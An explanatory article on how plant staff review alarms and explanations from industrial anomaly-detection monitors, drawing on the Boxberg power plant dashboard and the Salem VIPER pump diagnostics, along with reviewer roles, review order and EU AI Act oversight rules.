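# Human review of model explanations in safety-critical industrial monitoring

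## What does a reviewer see when a monitor raises an alarm?

Power plants, water works and factories record temperatures, pressures, flows and vibrations from hundreds of sensors, more than anyone can watch. Many companies run a monitor, a model that reads the data and raises an alarm when something looks abnormal or a failure looks likely. An alarm alone gives people little information, so many monitors also explain why it went off, with a ranking of sensors, a heatmap, a comparison with past data or a few lines of text. The reviewer is the person who judges the alarm and its explanation, and may be a control-room operator, a maintenance engineer or a diagnostic specialist.

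Unit Q of the Boxberg power plant in Germany is a reasonably representative setting. Four or five operators run the 900-megawatt unit from one control room, and they consider a shift good when almost nothing happens. When something does, they may have to search dozens or hundreds of signals across several screens. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues designed a dashboard to help with this search, described in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, that sits on top of a monitor. It ran on ten years of exported data rather than the live plant, but it includes many of the kinds of explanation a reviewer is likely to see.

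### From sensor readings to an alarm

The usual monitor learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it. This design is practical because plants try to repair equipment before it breaks, which makes examples of failure scarce. Wang, Li and Shi (2026) point out in *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* that a new or rarely failing machine offers only normal data.

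The model is often an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses all the readings into a short summary and then rebuilds them from it. The network learns to rebuild the patterns in its training data well and tends to do worse on new patterns. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies such networks to data from a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. Other monitors predict each sensor's value from its recent history. Both kinds of model produce an expected value for every sensor.

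The rest is arithmetic, which Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, lay out as a pipeline. Subtracting the expected value from the reading gives the residual. A scoring rule combines the residuals into one number, the anomaly score, and the alarm goes off when that score passes a threshold. A simple scoring rule, for readings $x_i$, expected values $\hat{x}_i$ and a normal spread $\sigma_i$ for each sensor, is

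$$s = \sum_i \left(\frac{x_i - \hat{x}_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 .$$

For example, a pump might have four sensors whose readings miss their expected values by 1, 1, 4 and 2 standard deviations. The score is the sum of the squares, 1 + 1 + 16 + 4 = 22. If the threshold is 15, the monitor raises an alarm.

Dividing each squared error by the total helps explain the alarm. The third sensor accounts for 16/22, or 73%, of the total, the fourth for 18%, and the other two for just under 5% each. This is a raw-error ranking, the simplest kind of attribution (any explanation that gives each sensor a share of the responsibility for the model's output). *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) uses the same rule, one squared error per input, for the communication networks of electrical substations. The 73% is a share of the squared error, not the probability that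 the fault lies at the third sensor. Squaring also raises that share, since without it the third sensor would account for 4 of 8, or half.

Someone also has to choose the threshold, usually from normal data alone, and may set it too high or too low. Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, used data from the pumps that bring cooling water to Salem, an American nuclear plant. They set the threshold at the highest error their autoencoder made on healthy data. The monitor detected waterbox fouling, a build-up of grass and debris from the river, with moderate success, but missed every instance of a fault in a pump's diffuser.

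Shi and colleagues had the opposite problem on SWaT, a standard set of recordings from a water-treatment testbed. They scored the residuals of five published detectors and set each threshold so that 99% of the normal training data fell below it. On later data, also from normal operation, the scores of four detectors exceeded their thresholds 78 to 80% of the time. The fifth detector's scores did so 1.3% of the time, close to the expected 1%. For the other four, the thresholds set on the training data no longer fitted the plant's normal operation, though the measurement could not identify the physical cause.

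Some monitors instead use a classifier, which learns from labelled examples of known faults and identifies the one that fits best. At Salem, three classifiers vote on whether a pump is healthy, is fouled or has the diffuser fault. A named fault is more useful than a general warning, but classifiers need past examples, and some of Salem's faults occurred only once between 2009 and 2020. Other models estimate remaining useful life, which *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) defines as the time until a system can no longer perform its function.

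### The explanation on the screen

At Boxberg, the reviewer first sees a bar chart of anomaly scores over time. Clicking on a bar opens a donut chart that ranks the sensors by raw error, and clicking on a sensor shows its actual trend and the autoencoder's expected trend. The dashboard also groups anomalies with similar patterns of error across the sensors and highlights similar past cases. If a field operator traced a matching anomaly two weeks earlier to a clogged roller mill, the mill is a sensible place to look again. All of these displays are based on the same residuals, so errors in the expected values affect all of them.

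A raw-error ranking needs residuals, and a classifier has none. SHAP works on almost any model. It borrows an idea from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a joint result among the players, with sensors as the players and the model's output as the result. Suppose two sensors, A and B, behave abnormally. With both at their normal values the score is 0. With only A abnormal it is 4, with only B abnormal it is 6, and with both it is 20. If A comes first it adds 4; if it comes after B it adds 14; the average is 9. For B the same sum gives 6 and 16, so 11, and the two shares add up to 20. With more sensors the method averages over every possible combination. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) gives the general formula:

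$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the full set of sensors, $S$ is any group that leaves out sensor $i$, and $f$ is the model's output when only the sensors in the group keep their actual readings.

*An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) applies a version of SHAP to a monitor of nuclear reactor signals. The method scores each signal by its contribution to the difference between the error in the flagged window and the error when the signal's baseline behaviour replaces its actual readings. In an autoencoder, every expected value depends on all the readings, so SHAP and raw-error shares can rank the same sensors differently. On the four-sensor pump, the two methods would give exactly the same shares if the expected values stayed fixed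 when the readings changed.

Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the readings, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most (Maged, Haridy and Shen, 2024, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*). The weights in that formula are the explanation. At Salem, LIME showed that one classifier leaned towards the diffuser fault mainly because a motor bearing's temperature was between about 91 and 108°F. Pashami and colleagues warn that LIME can be unstable, meaning that two nearly identical situations may get very different explanations.

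Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. The results are often shown as a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image or signal that mattered most. Grad-CAM, a common gradient method, was first used on photographs. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) describes a version for sensor signals that marks the influential stretches of time or ranges of frequency.

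Some monitors also explain an alarm in text. According to *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026), SHAP and LIME produce scores and plots for model developers, and a machine shop may lack the expertise to decide from such a plot whether to replace a cutting tool. After talking to operators, Dix and colleagues added a short written summary to their dashboard. The summary follows a fixed template, in which a score above the 75th percentile becomes "very high". The Salem software instead uses language models, which can answer questions about a diagnosis. Unlike a template, a language model isn't limited to restating what the system has already computed.

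### Three questions, and what a wrong answer costs

A reviewer may use an explanation to find out whether the alarm is real, where the fault is, or whether the model is reasoning soundly. A single chart usually doesn't answer all three questions, though it can appear to.

Whether an alarm is real depends on the distinction Pashami and colleagues draw between an anomaly, which is any significant deviation from the norm, and a fault, which is a deviation beyond what the equipment's specification permits. At Boxberg, a change in coal quality or a plant start-up can produce anomalies. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (2026) proposes explanations to help operators tell a failure from a shift in the data. A reviewer who believes a false alarm, where there is no fault, causes an unnecessary intervention, while a missed fault, which nobody acts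 on, results in failure.

A missed fault can cost far more than a false alarm. The clearest figures come from the truck maker Scania, not from plants. *A Cost-Sensitive Transformer Model for Prognostics Under Highly Imbalanced Industrial Data* (2024) assigns a cost of $10 to a false alarm and $500 to a missed fault. *SCANIA Component X Dataset* (2024), which covers a different truck component, assigns 7 to 10 to an unnecessary alarm and 200 to 500 to a missed or late one. Under the $10 and $500 rule, acting on an alarm is cheaper whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 10/510, or about 2%, so a reviewer would have to be about 98% sure that an alarm is false before dismissing it. The ratio may be much smaller in a power plant, where an unneeded shutdown is also expensive, but the same calculation applies.

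Review can help only with faults that were missed because a person rejected the monitor's alarm. Salem's autoencoder raised no alarms for the diffuser faults, so there was no explanation to review.

If the alarm is real, the maintenance crew needs to know where to go. Pashami and colleagues describe how a mistake at this stage leads the crew to replace healthy parts without preventing the failure. The plant then pays for both the unneeded repair and the breakdown.

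Whether the model is sound is a separate question, because a model can be right about today's alarm for a bad reason. Pashami and colleagues give the example of a fault that happened to occur only in winter. A model trained on that year's data may associate the fault with cold weather and miss it in summer. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found a real case in product inspection, using photographs instead of sensor readings. A simple anomaly detector did well on several products, but heatmaps and a breakdown by image frequency showed that it relied partly on fine-grained detail in irrelevant background. When the researchers switched to a better method of resizing the pictures, that detail vanished, and the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Misjudging the model's soundness may do no harm today, but it affects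 every later alarm, as well as faults that should raise an alarm and don't.

A monitor can raise an alarm because its model lacks information, even when the equipment is working. In an example from *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023), an office building in India used a different amount of energy than a commercial model had predicted from the weather and the time. The attribution led the researchers to conclude that the building's equipment was most likely fine and that the model lacked full calendar information. A reviewer who used that attribution to look for a broken machine would probably have found none.

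### Faithful, correct and misleading

The question "Is this a good explanation?" is therefore too vague to answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, distinguishes two properties that people tend to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction but notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers have to judge faithfulness through proxies, which may capture different aspects of it.

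In a plant, an explanation also needs to be correct about the machine, meaning that it points to the component or condition actually at fault, because the reviewer cares more about the pump than about the model. Dix and colleagues want this from their dashboard, which they intend to give insight into the state of the process as well as into the model.

In the pump example, the third sensor might measure bearing temperature and the first might measure flow in a cooling line, while the real trouble is a partial blockage in that line. The ranking assigns 73% to bearing temperature and under 5% to flow. It is faithful to how the score arose, but wrong about the machine. Having learned from text in which blocked lines often go with hot bearings, a language model might write that the cooling line is probably blocked. That diagnosis would be correct, but it wouldn't faithfully explain what drove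 the score.

An explanation is misleading if it moves the reviewer towards a wrong decision, so the same explanation can mislead one reviewer and not another. An engineer who knows the pump may see the hot bearing in the donut chart, think of the cooling and check the cooling line. A newer colleague may be misled by the ranking in the same chart and order a new bearing.

Plausibility makes this worse when the reviewer wants to understand the model. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that an unfaithful but plausible explanation may deceive people into believing that a model follows a rationale it does not. But when the reviewer wants to find the fault, a perfectly faithful ranking does just as much damage if it sends the crew to the wrong component.

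## Who has the authority to accept or reject an alarm?

Several people usually share this decision. Control room staff decide whether to act on the alarm, an engineer may decide what caused it, and whoever sets the repair date decides how long the plant runs with the problem. Job titles and powers vary between plants, and in a small water works one person may do several of the jobs below.

### The people who handle an alarm

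The control-room operator sees the alarm first and has the most power over the running plant. Within the plant's procedures, an operator can reduce load, switch to a standby pump or shut equipment down, sometimes with only minutes to decide. Operators also know about current conditions, such as a start-up or a test, that make odd readings normal. They usually can't change the monitor's threshold or the date of a repair. The operators at Boxberg thought AI should only alert them.

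*On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0*, a 2023 position paper by Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer, describes three types of user, based on talks with manufacturing companies. A machine operator has little time, so needs short explanations, and only has to catch the model's obvious mistakes in one process step. A field expert has more time and must also catch subtler errors. An AI expert must find out why predictions go wrong. The paper does not test whether tailored explanations improve anyone's decisions.

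To tailor explanations, the paper's method trains a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests on the inputs, to imitate the real model. A shallow tree is quicker to read than a deep one but imitates the model less accurately. The operator has the least time to check an explanation and would therefore get the shallowest tree, which is the least faithful to the model.

Field operators go to the machine, where they can hear a worn bearing, spot a leak or read a gauge that isn't connected to the monitor. They can usually report back within the hour, and they may operate local valves when the control room asks. A sensor's percentage share of the error is little use to them unless it comes with a location and something to check.

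The maintenance planner schedules work over days or weeks and knows which parts are in stock, which crews are free and when the next shutdown is due. Planners rarely judge whether an alarm is real, but a planner who moves an urgent job to next month has in effect overruled the alarm, perhaps without seeing it. The most useful explanation for a planner is an estimate of how long the repair can wait, with its uncertainty.

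Reliability engineers know how this type of machine has failed before. They may have days to look at a case, and can reject a diagnosis, recommend a different repair or ask for a new threshold. The full sensor ranking, the trends behind it and similar past cases are useful to them.

A remote diagnostic centre watches similar equipment at many sites, so its specialists may recognise a fault that the plant has never had, but they may not know that someone changed a filter there this morning. They often have hours instead of minutes to review an alarm, and normally they can only advise. The explanations they are shown can be more detailed, as in VIPER, a nuclear maintenance tool that covers the same pump faults as the Salem monitor. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) describe how a monitoring and diagnostics engineer can use VIPER's diagnostics screen to investigate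 a discrepancy. They propose a chat window for operators who don't know machine learning, but warn that a user who fails to notice a wrong answer may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The model developer can change the monitor but has no authority over the plant. Developers know what the training data left out and can interpret technical attributions such as SHAP. They can seldom help with the current alarm, because retraining a complex model can take hours or days, according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN. Different reviewers may also give them conflicting feedback.

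The guidebook reports that most explanations suit technical experts and give operators limited insight. It also reports that operators, unlike designers, often don't separate the model from the explanation. An operator with the authority to reject alarms may therefore reject a correct one because the sensor ranking that explains it makes no sense.

Safety engineers do most of their work before any alarm goes off. They decide the limits at which equipment must shut down, who may bypass those limits, and whether the plant can count the monitor as a safeguard. An explanation of one alarm is weak evidence for these decisions. Safety engineers need to know how often the monitor misses faults and what else would stop an accident when it does.

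### Why protection systems don't wait for review

Some faults develop too fast for any of these people to respond to. A turbine that suddenly loses its electrical load can speed up dangerously within seconds. Plants therefore have automatic protection systems that shut down (trip) equipment when a measurement crosses a fixed limit.

The time available is roughly the distance to the limit divided by the rate of change. If the pressure in a vessel is 4 bar below its limit and rising by half a bar per second, there are 8 seconds left. Nobody can read and judge a sensor ranking in that time. If a bearing is 20°C below its limit and warming by half a degree an hour, there are 40 hours, which is enough to send someone to look, call an engineer and compare past cases. This assumes a steady rate, so a fault that accelerates leaves less time.

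Protection systems trip machines automatically partly for speed and partly because a missed trip may destroy the machine or kill someone. An unnecessary trip interrupts production, but designers accept some of these to avoid missing a necessary one. They also prefer simple rules that engineers can test in advance. For American reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's General Design Criterion 20 calls for a protection system that starts automatically.

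People still make the slower decisions: whether to inspect, reduce load, keep running or repair, and whether to restart after a trip. An operator can usually trip equipment early by hand, but a plant should require separate approval to prevent a trip. If a monitor's explanation suggests that a temperature sensor has failed, that may justify testing the sensor, but not switching off the protection that relies on it.

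### One alarm, from detection to work order

The four-sensor pump from the previous section shows how the roles work together. Bearing temperature ranks first, although the real fault is a partial blockage in the cooling line. The rest of the example is invented, but each step is ordinary.

The alarm goes off at two in the morning. The control-room operator sees that the bearing is 20°C below its trip limit and still warming. The operator believes the alarm and slows the pump, and the temperature levels off. A field operator checks the pump and finds a hot bearing but no leak or unusual noise. The control-room operator writes the lower speed in the shift log and files a maintenance request that reads "hot bearing".

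In the morning the planner reads the request, finds that a new bearing will arrive next week and schedules the job for nine days later. The remote diagnostic centre notices that cooling flow is slightly low and emails the reliability engineer to suggest checking the line. The engineer sees that maintenance already has a job open and assumes the crew will check the cooling. The model developer has nothing to fix, since the monitor raised an alarm about a real fault. Nobody calls the safety engineer, because nobody has asked to change the trip limit.

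On the ninth day a technician replaces the bearing and runs the pump for an hour at its reduced speed. The temperature looks fine, and the supervisor signs the work order. The next shift returns the pump to full speed, and the new bearing heats up.

Everyone here made a defensible decision, but nobody decided that the bearing was the cause. The operator meant "hot bearing" as an observation and thought maintenance would find the cause, but the planner took it as a diagnosis the control room had already made.

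It was also unclear during the wait whether the operator or the planner was responsible for the pump. The pump was safe to run for nine days only at reduced speed, and that condition was in the shift log but not on the maintenance request. With twelve-hour shifts, 18 crews had to pass it on correctly. It would have helped to record on the work order who accepted the diagnosis, and who agreed that the pump could keep running and on what conditions.

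### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed oversight rules, but they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As of December 2026, they don't yet apply to plant monitors.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems to let people oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article mentions taking interpretation tools into account, but it doesn't require a sensor ranking or any other particular explanation.

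The power to stop the system under Article 14 applies to the AI system, not the pump, so it is less useful for a monitor than it may seem. If a monitor only gives advice, switching it off leaves the pump running without the warning.

Article 26 covers the deployer, which here is the company running the plant. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must tell workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is short for equipment that a plant may open up once a year.

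The deployer remains free to organise its own staff, so the article doesn't specify whether an operator or an engineer should make the final decision. But whoever is chosen must have authority, so a remote specialist who can only send emails would probably not be enough.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. One reason was that technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published and that the rest are still in development.

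Many existing monitors may be exempt from the duties for longer. A system already in service before the start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. A private company could therefore install a monitor in 2029 without these duties, provided the supplier had sold an identical one in the EU before December 2027. A plant that retrains its monitor every year would need to check whether retraining counts as a significant change.

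The same regulation also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. These must reflect the Act's design rules, including Article 14 on human oversight, but they don't have to reflect Article 26, which covers the duty to assign competent overseers. A factory may therefore get a machine built for human oversight without being required to assign competent people to oversee it.

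A monitor's high-risk status depends largely on whether it is a safety component. The 2026 regulation defines this as a component meant to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises the Commission's draft guidelines. Under these guidelines, a system in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a safety component, it helps to run a service such as water or electricity supply, and a government has designated its user as a critical entity. The same monitor could therefore be high-risk at a water company with this designation and not at one without it.

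In the European Commission's draft examples, small differences can determine whether a system is high-risk. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, but a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines isn't, because the existing safety systems keep working independently. An anomaly detector for an electricity grid is high-risk if it supports critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown. The Commission also describes a grid anomaly detector that isn't high-risk, because a human operator checks the anomalies and the tool only gives the operator more information for the decision.

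That reasoning is circular, because the operator's check helps to exempt the monitor from the rules that would require a competent operator with time to check it. In another example, a tool that warns of grid outages is exempt partly because a wrong warning doesn't cause an outage. That addresses false alarms, but not outages that the tool misses while the control room is relying on it. The draft is stricter about hiring software, which can still be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision, as Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains. That article still called the guidelines a draft on 12 November 2026, so the examples may change.

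Outside the EU, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. This voluntary guidance recommends trained staff, continued human oversight and a safe fallback for when the AI fails. It treats output that is hard to explain as a risk but does not require a particular kind of explanation, and it advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

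The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has mostly regulated the people and the plant. Under its long-standing rules, only licensed operators may work a reactor's controls, and one must be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating. These rules ensure that a competent person has the power to shut the reactor down, but they don't guarantee an explanation for every alarm. In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the commission ranks uses by how much the machine decides, from assisting a person to full autonomy, and expects more autonomous uses to receive more scrutiny. A monitor that only advises would be among the less autonomous uses. The commission has been rewriting its regulations since an executive order of May 2025, so the details may change.

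### One reader or two?

The best argument for leaving the decision with the operator on shift is that they can act on it at once. The operator also knows about recent events, such as a test that morning or a change of coal the day before, which a remote specialist would have to ask about. If one person is clearly responsible for the decision, nobody can assume that someone else is dealing with the alarm.

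Passing cases to more specialised staff can also create a queue. Mendoza and colleagues describe how Volvo ran three repair lines, each more specialised than the last. Staff on the less specialised lines kept misjudging how hard a job was and sending it on, which created a bottleneck. These were repair jobs rather than alarms, but a diagnostic centre that receives every doubtful alarm could have the same problem.

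The case for a second, independent reader is that the operator's position makes some mistakes more likely. An operator may be busy with other tasks, and dismissing an alarm is the quickest way to get back to them. If the dismissal is wrong, the damage may appear weeks later on another shift. A second check has legal precedents. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing, but it has no such rule for plants. American nuclear quality rules have long required work to be inspected by someone who didn't do it.

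Whether to add a second reader depends on how much worse a missed fault is than an unnecessary intervention. If 10 of every 100 alarms are real, and an operator dismisses one in ten of the real ones and accepts one in five of the false ones, the plant misses 1 fault and makes 18 unnecessary interventions. If an equally good second reader, whose mistakes are unrelated to the operator's, checks every alarm the operator dismissed, and the plant acts when either of them accepts an alarm, it misses only 0.1 faults but makes 32.4 unnecessary interventions. The second reader prevents 0.9 missed faults but adds 14.4 unnecessary interventions. That is worthwhile if a missed fault is more than 16 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, ignoring the reader's time.

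The two readers' mistakes may well be related, especially if the same chart misleads both. If the second reader catches only half the faults the first missed, the break-even ratio rises to about 29. A second reader would still be worthwhile at Scania's costs of $500 and $10, but might not be at a plant with expensive shutdowns.

A reliability engineer who looks at the trends before seeing the ranking or the operator's verdict is probably a more independent second reader than a model developer. Yamani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis suggesting that people with more experience of AI are more likely to trust it.

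A plant can also divide authority by type of decision. Operators should be free to slow or stop equipment without asking anyone, since a second opinion would mostly add delay. A second reader is more useful before someone dismisses an alarm on critical equipment or orders a repair based on an explanation. When there are hours or days to spare, as there were with the pump, that reader has time to ask about the cooling line.

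## What evidence is combined in a review, and in what order?

In the pump example, the clue about the cooling line came only after the planner had scheduled a new bearing. Following a set order of checks might have revealed it sooner.

Reviewers should usually start with the checks that take the least time and effort. They should also look at evidence that doesn't depend on the model before they read the model's explanation, because a reviewer who has already read a diagnosis may look mainly for things that fit it. When time is short, making the equipment safe comes before the review.

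| Step | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Check the instruments | An alarm caused by a faulty sensor | Whether a real change is harmful |
| Compare the raw trend with the expected one | A momentary spike, or a model that expects the wrong value | The cause of a real departure |
| Check the operations log | A planned change, such as a start-up or a test | A fault that began during the planned change |
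| Read the attribution | A model that relied on an irrelevant sensor, if the attribution is faithful | Whether the top sensor is anywhere near the fault |
| Look up related alarms and past work orders | Causes that would have set off other alarms | A cause that is new to the plant |
| Send someone to look | Faults that a person could see, hear or measure on the spot | Faults inside closed equipment |
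| Record the finding | Nothing about today's alarm, but it may save the next reviewer the same search | Whether the repair worked |

### A fouling alarm, step by step

VIPER is the software used for the Salem diagnoses. Idaho National Laboratory built it with PSEG, the utility that owns the plant. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates it on waterbox fouling, a common problem at Salem.

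A waterbox is a chamber through which river water enters the condenser tubes, where it cools steam from the turbine. When grass blocks some of the tubes, less water flows and each gallon warms more. For a fixed amount of heat, the temperature rise is inversely proportional to the flow. If the water normally warms by 14°F and the flow falls by 10%, the rise becomes 14/0.9, or about 15.6°F.

In the example, the model diagnosed fouling. LIME ranked the temperature rise first because it was above 14.59°F. LIME also listed the motor current, which was between 46.52 and 258.61 amps, a range that Walker and colleagues call acceptable. The example does not cover the remaining steps, which make up most of the review.

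A reviewer should check the thermometers first, because the temperature rise is one reading subtracted from another. If the outlet thermometer reads 1°F too high, a healthy rise of 14°F appears as 15°F, which is over the 14.59°F threshold even when there is no grass. The reviewer can compare the pump with its neighbour, which draws on the same river. Inlet pressure is even better evidence because it rises when a waterbox fouls and wasn't among the model's inputs, since Salem's staff measured it by hand. None of the seven areas on VIPER's main screen in 2023 tested a sensor, so the reviewer had to think of checking the thermometers.

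The reviewer looks at the trend next. Debris accumulates, so a steady climb fits fouling better than a jump between two readings does. A jump suggests a sensor problem or a switched pump. VIPER plots recent readings and a 24-hour forecast with a 95% band. The forecast only extends the signal's recent behaviour, so it doesn't show what to expect from a healthy pump. To judge what is normal, the reviewer has a curve of the readings in the training data. The temperature rise in the example was towards the high end of that curve. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with an expected value for today's conditions would be, because normal temperatures differ between summer and winter.

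The Boxberg dashboard draws an expected trend. Without it, operators there have to look up a sensor's limits in the control system and compare them with the readings by hand. Dix and colleagues class this display as a counterfactual explanation. Such explanations normally show the smallest change in the readings that would clear the alarm, but theirs shows the autoencoder's reconstruction, which needs no extra computation. The reviewer can see the expected trend, but not how far a reading would have to fall to clear the alarm.

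The operations log may explain the change without any fault. VIPER displays log entries with the trends, since a large deviation may only mean that someone turned a pump off. For this alarm, a reviewer should also look for a change in power. At constant flow, more heat from the turbine causes a larger temperature rise, even if the tubes are clean. An empty log makes fouling more likely, though it may also mean that nobody recorded an operating change.

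The attribution becomes useful only after that. An engineer would expect the temperature rise to rank first for fouling, so the ranking makes sense. The motor current is less helpful. It usually rises with fouling, but a range more than 200 amps wide can't show whether it has risen, so the reviewer needs its trend too. The ranking also supports the diagnosis less than it seems to, because it describes the same model that produced the diagnosis, and a faulty thermometer will make both wrong.

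Reviewers at Salem can easily leave the attribution until fourth because each pump has only about half a dozen signals. At Boxberg, an operator may face hundreds of signals and needs the attribution ranking to decide which trends to open. A reasonable compromise is to check a short, fixed list of signals for the equipment first, then use the ranking to find any others.

VIPER also displays the model's confidence, which may be unreliable when readings differ from the training data. Walker and colleagues trained several models to predict the temperature of a pump motor, using only data in which the water warmed by 15°F or less, and tested them on data in which it warmed by more. Each prediction came with a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the range contained it 43% of the time for readings fairly close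 to the training data and 4% of the time for the most distant ones. For another model, the figures were 18% and 0%. The study tested temperature predictions rather than fault diagnoses, but fouling also pushes readings towards values that are rare in the training data.

Related alarms and past work orders help identify the cause. A low-oil alarm on the same motor, for example, would suggest a different problem. Past records also show which faults are common. In the Salem data, about 46,000 records are labeled as fouling and 502 as the diffuser fault, a ratio of 92 to 1. At that ratio, the readings would have to be 92 times more likely under a diffuser fault than under fouling for the two to be equally probable. The records count hours rather than separate faults, so one long episode can inflate the ratio. The records also aren't independent of the model, because the researchers used work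 orders, which contain mistakes, to date the faults it was trained on.

By this point a visit has a clear purpose. A field operator can read the inlet pressure and inspect the racks and screens that keep debris out of the pumps. Blocked condenser tubes are harder to confirm, since opening a waterbox probably means stopping its pump. Losing one pump can reduce the unit's output, and losing more than half the pumps forces a shutdown. A visit can also reveal problems that no sensor covers. Walker and colleagues warn that when sensors replace manual inspections, nobody is there to notice a leaking pipe on an unrelated system.

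The last step is to record what the person found, separately from the model's diagnosis. The Boxberg dashboard has buttons to confirm or object to an anomaly and a box for comments, and operators had more concerns about these than about any other part of the dashboard. They worried about a colleague who always clicks "object". If developers retrained the model on those clicks, it could stop showing real anomalies. They also expected operators to leave conflicting comments, so the next person to see the same anomaly would have to work out which was right. A record such as "inlet pressure high, grass on the screen" would be more useful than either button.

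### What the Boxberg operators rated

The dashboard for the Boxberg monitor, a dense (fully connected) autoencoder, shows sensor contributions, expected trends, similar past cases, a written summary, and a list of the plant alarms that went off during the anomaly. The alarms come from the control system's log, so they are the evidence most likely to contradict the model, although they may rely on some of the same sensors.

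The search for similar cases is less certain than it looks on screen. It depends on a clustering algorithm, and Dix and colleagues, who tried several, say the choice of algorithm needs more analysis. A match means only that the sensor errors look alike, so its value depends on what someone wrote down about the earlier case. Field operators at Boxberg do keep a log book of repairs.

In September 2023 the researchers took the dashboard to a training centre in Lübbenau, where operators from the plant were on a regular training day. They presented it to the whole group and then interviewed five people individually for about 15 minutes each. The five included control-room and field operators, with experience from a few months to 40 years. The interviewees rated each part of the dashboard from 0, "not helpful at all", to 4, "absolutely helpful".

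All five operators gave the sensor-contribution chart the top mark and said it would help them decide where to send the field operator. Most also gave the top mark to the comparison of actual and expected trends. The researchers had doubted whether the related alarms would add anything, since the control system already displays every alarm, but the operators rated them highly because they wouldn't have to search for the relevant ones.

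The operators also asked for changes. One wanted a line on the bar chart that each user could move to mark a critical anomaly score. That would suit people who prefer early warnings, but two shifts could then get different alarms from the same plant. Others said a new field operator might not understand the equipment codes used to label sensors on the chart. After the workshop, the researchers added the written summary and a decoder for the codes. The operators therefore rated the other four kinds of explanation but not the summary.

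These ratings are good evidence that operators want this information in one place, but weak evidence that it improves decisions. The interviewers had helped build the dashboard, which may have made people rate it more generously, and the ratings did not measure whether anyone could tell a real anomaly from a false one. The study reports no case in which the researchers showed an operator a wrong ranking. This gap is serious for the most popular chart, because operators plan to use it to decide where to send people.

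### VIPER's test cases and user studies

Walker and colleagues reported in 2024 how VIPER's three classifiers did on four test cases with known answers. All three correctly identified a healthy pump and one case of fouling. On a diffuser fault, two were right and the third chose fouling. Two of the three missed the other case of fouling, so the majority vote was wrong.

The most confident model's answer was right in all four cases. But four cases are too few to choose a voting rule, and the earlier temperature test is a reason not to rely on confidence. VIPER also warns the user when readings fall outside the training data. It gave that warning in all four cases, including the two that every model got right, so the warning did not help distinguish good diagnoses from bad ones. The researchers suspect that the method behind it fitted the training data too closely.

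In the case that the vote got wrong, all three models ranked the temperature rise first, but only one found the fouling. A reviewer who asked only whether the ranking looked sensible couldn't have told the right diagnosis from the wrong ones. A manual reading of the inlet pressure might have shown which was right.

VIPER has changed a lot in response to its users. People who tried the first version in 2022 wanted to follow the model's reasoning and have it resemble their own, so the developers added historical context. The 2024 report describes two further studies.

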